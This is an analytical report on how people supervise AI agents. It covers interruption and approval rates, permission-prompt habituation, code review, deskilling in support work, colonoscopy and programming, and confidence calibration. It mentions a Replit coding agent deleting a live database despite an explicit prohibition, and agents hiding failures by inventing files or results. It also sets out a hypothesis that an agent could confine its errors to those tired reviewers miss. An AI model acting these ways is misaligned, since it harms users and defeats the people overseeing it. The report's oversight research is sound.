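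Turn length is the study's closest measure of agent latency. The near-doubling at the 99.9th percentile concerns only the longest one in a thousand turns. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th was also steady. The longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation. People may also have come to trust the agent with bigger jobs. But a more capable model can finish the same job sooner, so a longer turn isn't evidence that the agent is better or worse.

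The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users could have caused this drop even if established users didn't change their habits. If new users doubled the number of turns but took no long ones, the 99.9th percentile of turn length would fall to what had been the 99.8th percentile.

The staff series is the only one that pairs human involvement with a measure of quality. While interventions fell by about 40 per cent, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled, which is better evidence of improvement than a falling intervention rate alone. However, Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded. The success rate also covers only those tasks, while the intervention count is an average over all sessions. The users are also unusual because they work for the company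 that builds the agent.

### Reasons for stopping

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Users had enough help to carry on alone in 7 per cent, wanted to do the next step themselves in another 7 per cent, and had changed their requirements in 5 per cent. So perhaps a third of interruptions resemble overrides, and in some of those the user supplied a fact the agent had no way of knowing.

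The agent also stopped on its own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarifying a vague request (13 per cent), asking for missing passwords or access (12 per cent) and getting approval before acting (11 per cent). Many of these pauses are the same kind of escalation the refund agent makes when it is unsure, though stopping for a missing password is little evidence of whether the agent doubts its judgement.

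Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Are experienced users watching more closely?

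Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes from this that regulators should not require people to approve every action. If the explanation is wrong, experienced users may be supervising less.

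The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but experienced users still interrupt only about 9 turns in 100.

The most experienced users may have worked differently from the start. The two experience curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, weekends included. If one newcomer in ten is a heavy user who auto-approves 45 per cent of her sessions from her first day, and the other nine auto-approve 17 per cent and never get near 750 sessions, the rate will be about 20 per cent among newcomers and 45 per cent at 750 sessions, even though nobody has changed. Comparing each heavy user's early sessions with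 her later ones would show how much of the rise comes from users changing their behaviour.

Every new user started with manual approval, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred from the start. Anthropic makes this point and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

Auto-approval is also measured as a share of sessions, while interruption is measured as a share of turns, and the published interruption curve pools sessions with and without permission requests. Some rise in interruptions should follow automatically from the rise in auto-approval, because users who have switched off permission requests can't refuse one and can only interrupt. How much of the rise this explains depends on how much more often people interrupt in auto-approved sessions than in manual ones, which the pooled curve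 hides. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, and experience doesn't change how people behave within each kind, then moving from 20 to 40 per cent auto-approval raises interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent only if users interrupt 1 per cent of turns in manual sessions and 21 per cent in auto-approved ones. That gap is very large, though perhaps not impossible. Separate curves for the two kinds of session would show how much of the rise comes from the shift to auto-approval.

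Turns may also contain more work when experienced people write the prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. Claude rated each person's expertise at the particular task, which isn't the same as how many sessions they had completed. But if new and experienced users' turns differed by a similar amount, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to about 0.75 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn rose.

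Active monitoring is still a plausible account of what some programmers do, and it suits software because people can run the tests afterwards and restore an earlier version. But the February figures don't distinguish it very well from a mixture of heavier users, longer turns and impatience with a slow agent.

### Interruptions are a small part of disagreement

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents publicly. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, which is close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. The rate was stable over the months of the study, but the data don't show how individual users' rates change with experience, so they neither confirm nor contradict the rise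 to 9 per cent.

Users waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model classified these replies, with human checks on a sample, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. In the login example, the programmer who types "that broke the password reset" after the agent has stopped has disagreed with it just as much as one who interrupts, but a dashboard that counted only interruptions would not record her objection.

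The two sources disagree about how often Claude Code stops to ask questions. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, less often than people interrupted it, while Anthropic reports that it asked more often than people interrupted it. The developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters working on public projects, and the two teams may not have counted questions in the same way. Until the disagreement is explained, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent will ask for help often enough to make up for a person who has stopped checking.

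### What happens at the permission prompt

Permission requests are closer to the refund clerk's situation, since the agent proposes one action and the person accepts or refuses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97 per cent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If Anthropic counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7 to 3 per cent, but this drop is as ambiguous as any other fall in an override rate.

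Users' settings also make the trend harder to interpret. By June 2026, half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all approval requests bypassed. Exempting only harmless commands leaves the riskier ones in the count, which should raise a user's refusal rate, while users who exempt nearly everything drop out of the count.

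The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work. Some of those plans may have been good, since a user may reject one only because she has thought of something else she wants. But the figure does show that people who approve individual commands with little scrutiny still examine some plans. This also fits the 400,000-session study, in which Anthropic estimated that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Checking the plan is a sensible use of limited attention if the agent then sticks to it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would, treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

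To find out whether people read individual requests, Anthropic had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers refused it, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent.

Anthropic also reports that testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence so far that the detection rate falls as people keep approving things, which the refund example had to assume. It might overstate the effect of repetition, because the people who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to approve requests from the start. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a ruined database would not have hurt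 them, so they had less reason to look than a programmer on her own machine. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful, and the dangerous command was meant to be obvious.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. Since 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans have by default sent each action to an automated check instead of to the user. Approval rates from after the change can't be compared directly with those from earlier in the series, which began in February, because a user who approves nothing by hand in September may have decided to trust the agent or may never have opened the settings. Charts of approval rates over time should mark the date of such a change.

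### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

In a position paper published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues give a much bleaker account of experience than Anthropic does. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more reliably an automated machine runs, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. They argue that people who spend their days approving an agent's work become worse at judging it, partly through fatigue and partly because they lose skills they no longer use.

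The training loop they warn of could make this worse. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success when evaluating or retraining the agent. The next version therefore tends to produce more of what tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the reviewer even less to examine, so her approvals become a less reliable sign that the agent acted correctly. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the developer optimises for approval instead of correctness. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict which failures reviewers overlook could confine its problems to those. They point to research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or results.

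The paper contains no new data and describes the loop as "potential". The evidence for individual links is stronger than the evidence for the whole loop. Research on other kinds of automation supports the claim that reviewers lose attention, and Anthropic's result with a planted command now supports it for a coding agent. It is common knowledge in the field that developers train on user approval, but nobody has shown that an agent's output gets easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring this by tracking the agent's style alongside signs of reviewer fatigue.

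They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan with many steps is running. Anthropic's February figures give the objection some support, since people did change how they supervised, but that doesn't establish that the new way of supervising works as well.

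One of their proposals is to track whether people disagree with an agent less often over time or as tasks become more complex. A decline over time is ambiguous, for the reasons the refund shop illustrates. A decline as tasks become more complex is more informative, because agents usually make more mistakes on harder tasks, so a reviewer who objects less to them is probably not keeping up.

Claude Code's users pass that test on interruptions, which rose with task complexity. The figures look less reassuring for Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks there and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Involvement doesn't necessarily mean disagreement, and approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude also sometimes detected human involvement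 where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that operators check whether review time shrinks while approvals hold steady, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to optimize for it. For example, a programmer who knows that her manager counts interruptions can easily interrupt the agent just to raise the count.

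### When stepping in comes too late

Active monitoring depends on the user being able to stop an action before it does damage, or undo it afterwards. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a business founder's live database although he had forbidden changes at the time. He found out only after the database was gone, so the incident would not have shown up in an interruption rate.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases, including that case. They found that what a person could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between check-ins with a person, which is chosen when the agent is set up and not determined by the model alone. In some of the incidents, supervision had lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. All twelve types of failure they identified also occurred where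 people were involved at every step, so returning to manual approval would not have ruled out any of them. Incident databases contain only reported failures, so they can't show how common each type is.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions on its public interface are not easy to reverse. That is about 8,000 of the just under one million actions in its sample, and the decision to approve them beforehand is the only oversight they get.

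### Reviewing the finished code

Programmers can also catch errors after the agent has finished. On GitHub, a website where much of the world's software is developed, an agent or a person submits a proposed change as a pull request, and someone usually reviews it before merging it into the shared code. Many pull requests and their reviews are public, so researchers can study reviewers without relying on the company that sells the agent.

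*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. It compares each reviewer's earlier and later reviews, so it handles the problem of heavy users better than Anthropic's curves do. Between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive, but the paper attributes this to growing queues, so the delay isn't a sign of more careful reading.

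A related paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the rise went with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against the explanation that agents were improving month by month. The pattern held for only 65 per cent of reviewers. Approval rates and comment counts can't rule out the possibility that reviewers also learn which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them. If they do, the code they see would get better with their experience, and they would be right to approve more of it.

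Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report a trend in the other direction in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to near 14 per cent by early 2026, which is the usual level for human work. They present this as the opposite of habituation, but more pull requests could be getting a review while experienced reviewers look less closely at each one.

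They also found that the definition of an independent reviewer could reverse a result. For 40 per cent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to make it. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work. An operator has to choose a definition before plotting anything and then keep it fixed.

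Studies disagree about how much discussion agent code gets. Agarwal and colleagues found that it got less discussion than human code and was merged much faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on the work of four of the five agents it examined than on human work, and *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found slightly more discussion of agent code and a longer median time to merge. Much of this disagreement could come from differences in the agents and projects sampled, or from comments posted by automated tools, which make human reviewers' effort look greater than it was unless researchers remove them.

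Public records don't show whether anybody read the code, because a merge record has no field for it. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, relied instead on self-reports, privately asking the firm's two engineers whether they read every changed line of the pull requests that agents had built.

*SWE-chat* comes closest to comparing people's acceptance of agent-written code with an outside check on it. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the code, users kept 65 per cent of what it wrote, compared with 56 per cent in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny. They also ran an automated security scanner over the changes, which flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per thousand lines where the agent wrote nearly everything and 0.15 where the writing was shared.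 The two kinds of session may have involved different kinds of software, and a scanner's warning isn't always a real fault. Even so, a manager who had only the acceptance figures would have rated the agent's work higher in the sessions where the scanner flagged more weaknesses.

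## What people can do when the AI is switched off: customer support, colonoscopy and programming

A programmer who approves nearly everything an agent writes may have learned which jobs to give it, or may have lost the ability to tell good code from bad. Her approval rate would look the same either way. A withdrawal test distinguishes the two by measuring how well people work without the AI.

### Before, with and after

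The test compares people's unaided performance before they had the AI, *U*₀, with their unaided performance afterwards, *U*₁. Most operators also know people's performance with the AI, *A*.

- *A* − *U*₀ is what the AI adds to the work.
- *U*₁ − *U*₀ is what people have learned or lost since they got it.
- *A* − *U*₁ is how much the work would suffer if the AI failed tomorrow.

Suppose the refund clerks decided 85 per cent of cases correctly before they had the agent and now decide 96 per cent correctly with it. If the shop hides the agent's proposals and the clerks still get 90 per cent right, they have learned something, but if they get only 75 per cent right, they have come to depend on the agent. Clerks also improve with ordinary experience, so a good test needs a comparison group that never had the agent.

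The test gives only indirect evidence of the detection rate, because a clerk who could decide a case alone may still approve a wrong proposal without reading it. But once she can no longer decide such cases alone, she has little chance of noticing a subtle mistake, however carefully she looks.

People's performance with an AI is a poor substitute for measuring what they can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. Their results in the middle phase overestimated what they could do in the last one. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

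### Customer support: what workers kept during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answer technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the workers are in the Philippines, and their customers are small businesses that need help with problems such as payroll or account access. An assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 suggests replies during the chat, which the worker can send, edit or ignore. Its makers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to chats handled by the best performers.

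The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because two trainers had to run all the introductory sessions and the budget capped the number of users. Workers on the same team therefore started in different months. The researchers compared the change in each worker's results after she got the assistant with the change over the same period among workers without it. Managers chose who went first, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The company did randomise about 50 workers in an earlier pilot, which gave similar results. However, the researchers couldn't identify the pilot's control group and had to compare its users with everyone else.

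With the assistant, workers resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, up 15 per cent from an average of 1.97. The average chat was 3.7 minutes shorter, down from 43 minutes. The share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The weakest fifth of workers resolved 36 per cent more problems an hour. The strongest fifth made no significant gain, and the share of problems they resolved and their customer ratings fell slightly.

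The company's closest equivalent to an acceptance rate is adherence, the share of suggestions that a worker adopts. It averaged 38 per cent and tended to rise. The least adherent third of workers began below 20 per cent and raised their rate by more than half by the fifth month, while the most adherent third stayed just above 50 per cent. Workers with more than a year in the job started at 30 per cent and those with less than three months at 37 per cent, but the two groups had converged after five months.

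Rising adherence can reflect growing trust in a useful tool, but it can also reflect over-reliance or learning. The best workers increased their adherence as fast as everyone else, although the assistant slightly worsened the quality of their chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them may have relied on it too much. The measure also counts a suggestion as adopted if the worker types something very similar, so the rate rises when workers learn the recommended phrasing, even if they would have used it without the suggestion.

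*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. The weakest fifth of support workers adopted 39 per cent of suggestions and the strongest fifth 18 per cent, whereas adherence at the American company hardly varied with skill. Again, these rates don't show whether the weakest workers were learning from the suggestions or relying on them.

Outages at the American company served as an unplanned test of how workers did without the assistant. It occasionally failed for a few minutes or hours, often for only some of the workers. On 10 September 2020 an engineer's load test crashed it, and almost 100 per cent of chats had no suggestions, compared with the usual 30 to 40 per cent.

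During outages, workers who had been using the assistant still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they got it. One month after adoption, their chats during outages were hardly shorter than before, but after three months they were clearly shorter. The improvement was concentrated among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages than before they got the assistant.

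Learning would produce this pattern, which is the best evidence from the three fields that people can learn from using an AI tool, though it is still fairly weak. The researchers knew how long each chat lasted but not whether it solved the problem, and a worker who gives up early also has short chats. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. Taken literally, the estimates would mean that workers were faster without the assistant than with it, since chats outside outages were only 10 to 15 per cent shorter than before. The workers who followed suggestions closely had chosen to do so, and may have been quicker learners to begin with.

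### Colonoscopy: a drop in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with fewer cancers later. AI software marks suspected growths on her screen as she works.

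*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that installed AI software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

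| | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After installation, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After installation, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A hospital that began collecting figures only after installing the AI would have just the last two rows, and would conclude that the AI raises detection by about three points. But comparison with the first row shows that doctors found adenomas less often with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI, because the unaided examinations they use as a baseline may come from doctors who have got used to having it.

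The AI-on figure also makes the deskilling explanation less certain. Both of the later rates were lower, which would also happen if the patients who came in early 2022 had fewer adenomas. This is plausible because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop in detection rates remained after a statistical adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the centres hadn't recorded why 37 per cent of the patients needed an examination. The researchers also didn't know how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and busier centres might have shortened inspections.

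Much of the drop came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure after installation would have been 26.4 per cent, a fall of two points instead of six. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

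The journal published several letters in reply. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating skill instead of losing it. If the AI reliably points out polyps, a doctor can spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what she has found. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov bring up serrated lesions, growths that can also become cancerous but were left out of the Polish detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They say their own study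 was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials to establish whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on the question.

Norwegian researchers and Mori have since published a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

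| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced endoscopists appear to have kept more than half of their gain, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group after adjusting for differences between patients and between endoscopists. The published figures for each doctor suggest why. Two of the inexperienced endoscopists, who both had above-average rates from the start, performed about a quarter of their group's examinations in the first phase and just over half in the last. If every doctor had kept her starting rate, this shift alone would have raised the group's rate from 31.9 to 35.8 per cent, so learning would explain almost none of the gain that appeared to last.

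For the experienced group, which most resembles the Polish doctors, the best estimate is a very small decline. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial is evidence against a drop as large as the Polish one but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a five-point change, but the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about twice as many.

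Training with AI could also help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better when working independently than those who trained without it. But the study included only six people, too few to tell whether the training or differences between the trainees explain the result.

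### Programming: learning something new with an assistant

Unlike the colonoscopy studies, which tested whether experts lose a skill they already have, Anthropic's trial of early 2026 tested whether people acquire a new one. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Because Trio was new to everyone, the group without the assistant shows roughly what people would have learned on their own.

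The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper reports 17 per cent. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 and 67 per cent in its text, but its chart shows about 50 and 65, which fits the difference in points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an agent's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by having to work out what was wrong.

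They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles:

| Style of use | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
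| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the programmers without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33 per cent. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish that the way people used the AI caused the difference. People chose their own style, some groups are tiny, and curious programmers might score well with any tool. The table does show a weakness in acceptance records. People who had the AI write everything scored 39 per cent, and people who had it write code and then asked about it scored 86 per cent. A log of accepted code wouldn't distinguish the two groups, because both took the AI's code.

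The quiz came straight after an exercise of at most 35 minutes, so it can't show what people would know after months in a job. The participants also used a chat assistant instead of an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require less human involvement. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a newer study of coding agents, reports a similar trade-off between higher productivity and poorer understanding.

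An earlier randomised trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), had more favourable results with learners aged 10 to 17. According to the survey *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a code generator helped them complete tasks and retain what they had learned, without harming their later work by hand.

Over longer periods, competitions that ban AI can test what people can do without it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website, from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of two supervised international contests that prohibit AI. Yao distinguishes programmers who use AI instead of practising from those who use it alongside practice. The two groups can submit equally good work online while differing in skill. The data are consistent with qualifying rounds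 admitting those who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead. But programmers choose how to practise and whether to compete, so the study can't show how much of the difference AI caused.

### Why the results differ

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, concludes that AI reliably improves people's performance while they have it, but that its effect on what they can do alone ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results vary with whether the person or the AI does the thinking. The review treats this as a strong but unproven explanation, because three of the studies it covers randomised the kind of assistance people got, but none randomised how people divided the thinking with the AI.

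It fits the support workers well. The assistant showed them a complete reply in the style of their best colleagues, and they could see at once how the customer reacted. An endoscopist can see from a marker on a bowel image where one polyp is, but learns little from it about how to search for the next. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI, as though they were waiting for the marker. Programmers could ask the coding assistant for either a finished answer or an explanation.

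Support workers also kept practising by writing many of their own replies, since they got no suggestion in 30 to 40 per cent of chats and turned down most of the suggestions they did get. Programmers who handed over both Trio tasks got no practice. But practice doesn't explain the difference between the two colonoscopy studies. The drop occurred in Poland, where doctors worked unaided in almost half of their examinations after the AI was installed, while the Norwegian doctors had it on for every examination in the middle phase. If the drop was real, the explanation Budzyń and colleagues prefer is more plausible than a lack of practice. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. A hospital might reverse such a lapse of attention faster than a loss of skill.

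Beginners generally gain more from AI because it can tell them things they don't know. The weakest support workers improved most, and only the inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial found more polyps with AI. That trial found no sign that they kept the gain once the AI was switched off. General experience also doesn't protect people from learning less when they use AI for something new. In the Trio trial, programmers without AI scored higher on average than those with it at every level of experience.

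The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The outage study timed chats, the colonoscopy studies counted growths found, and the Trio trial tested understanding. A support worker could get faster by copying good phrases without understanding the product any better, and only a test of her understanding would show this.

### Running a small test

The refund shop could hide the agent's proposal in a random 5 per cent of requests and let the usual clerk decide alone. In a blind audit, by contrast, a second person rechecks the case. The baseline is easiest to collect before launch, when clerks decide everything unaided and the shop only has to keep a sample and score it. A shop that has already launched the agent can no longer measure what its clerks could do before, but it can measure changes from now on, or introduce the agent at its next office a few clerks at a time,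 much as the software company did.

To protect customers, the agent can still decide each case the clerk handles without AI, but in the background. Once the clerk has committed to an answer, the software compares the two, and a second clerk settles any disagreement before any money is transferred. This catches every case in which the clerk is wrong and the agent is right. Where a mistake could hurt someone, an operator can instead use closed cases with known answers, though people may try harder when they know it is an exercise.

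The cost depends mainly on how small a change the shop wants to detect. Suppose clerks were right in 90 per cent of unaided cases before launch, a clerk needs one minute to check a proposal and five to decide alone, and another person takes five minutes to score each decision in both samples. With the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop, the figures are:

| Drop in unaided accuracy | Cases before and after | Weeks at 50 cases a week | Extra staff time |
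|---|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 80% | 200 each | 4 | About 47 hours |
| From 90% to 85% | 690 each | 14 | About 160 hours |

The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same clerk tend to be similar. At the start, the clerks and the agent together got about 4 per cent of cases wrong. If clerks working alone get 15 per cent wrong, handling 690 cases without the AI, and with no comparison in the background, would produce about 76 more errors.

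Clerks may also find another AI to ask. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the group without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25 per cent did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved this by moving to a platform that let them record screens. A shop might prefer to block outside chatbots on the refund desk's computers, which is less intrusive than recording screens.

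The shop should compare each clerk with her own baseline, because a change in who handles the AI-free cases can look like learning, as it did in Norway. It should also report accuracy with and without the agent separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for hospitals. If clerks still decide well alone but miss the agent's errors, the shop should look at workload and at how it presents the proposals. If their unaided accuracy has fallen, they need practice, and the test will provide very little, because fifty cases a week shared among ten clerks is one each per working day.

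## Confidence and escalation: the READY tests of enterprise agents

The refund shop's clerks review every proposal and leave more than nine in ten unchanged. If the agent's confidence showed which proposals were likely to be wrong, the shop could let the rest through without review and give its clerks more time for the doubtful ones. Confidence is much better suited to choosing cases for review than to measuring progress, although it is conveniently available with every decision, long before any complaint or return.

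### Where the figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to have the model state one with its answer, such as "full refund, 95 per cent". This takes almost no extra computation, but the model generates the figure like any other text, so it may not match how often such answers are right.

An operator can instead run the agent several times on the same request and count how often it reaches the same decision. If eight runs out of ten propose a full refund, the confidence is 80 per cent. But ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. And an agent that misreads the returns policy in the same way every time will score 100 per cent on a wrong decision.

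A third option is a separate model that takes the request and the proposed decision and estimates the chance that the decision is right. The operator has to train it on past cases with known answers, not just on decisions that clerks accepted.

Average confidence can rise under any of these methods without the agent getting better. A new model may tend to produce higher numbers, or someone may have told the agent to sound decisive. Easier cases would also raise the average.

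### Calibration in three bins

To check calibration, an operator sorts decisions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share rightᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of decisions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose the shop establishes the right answer for all 1,000 refunds in one week, then installs a new model and does the same again:

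| Stated confidence | Old model: decisions | Average confidence | Share right | New model: decisions | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 97% | 95% | 900 | 98% | 91% |
| 75% to 95% | 300 | 88% | 86% | 80 | 85% | 85% |
| Under 75% | 100 | 60% | 72% | 20 | 60% | 65% |

The old model's gaps are 2, 2 and 12 points, so its ECE is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, or 3.0 points. The new model's ECE is 0.9 × 7 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 5, or 6.4 points. Both models get 900 refunds right. A chart of average confidence would show the rise from 91 to 96 per cent, but not the increase from 30 to 81 in wrong decisions made with at least 95 per cent confidence.

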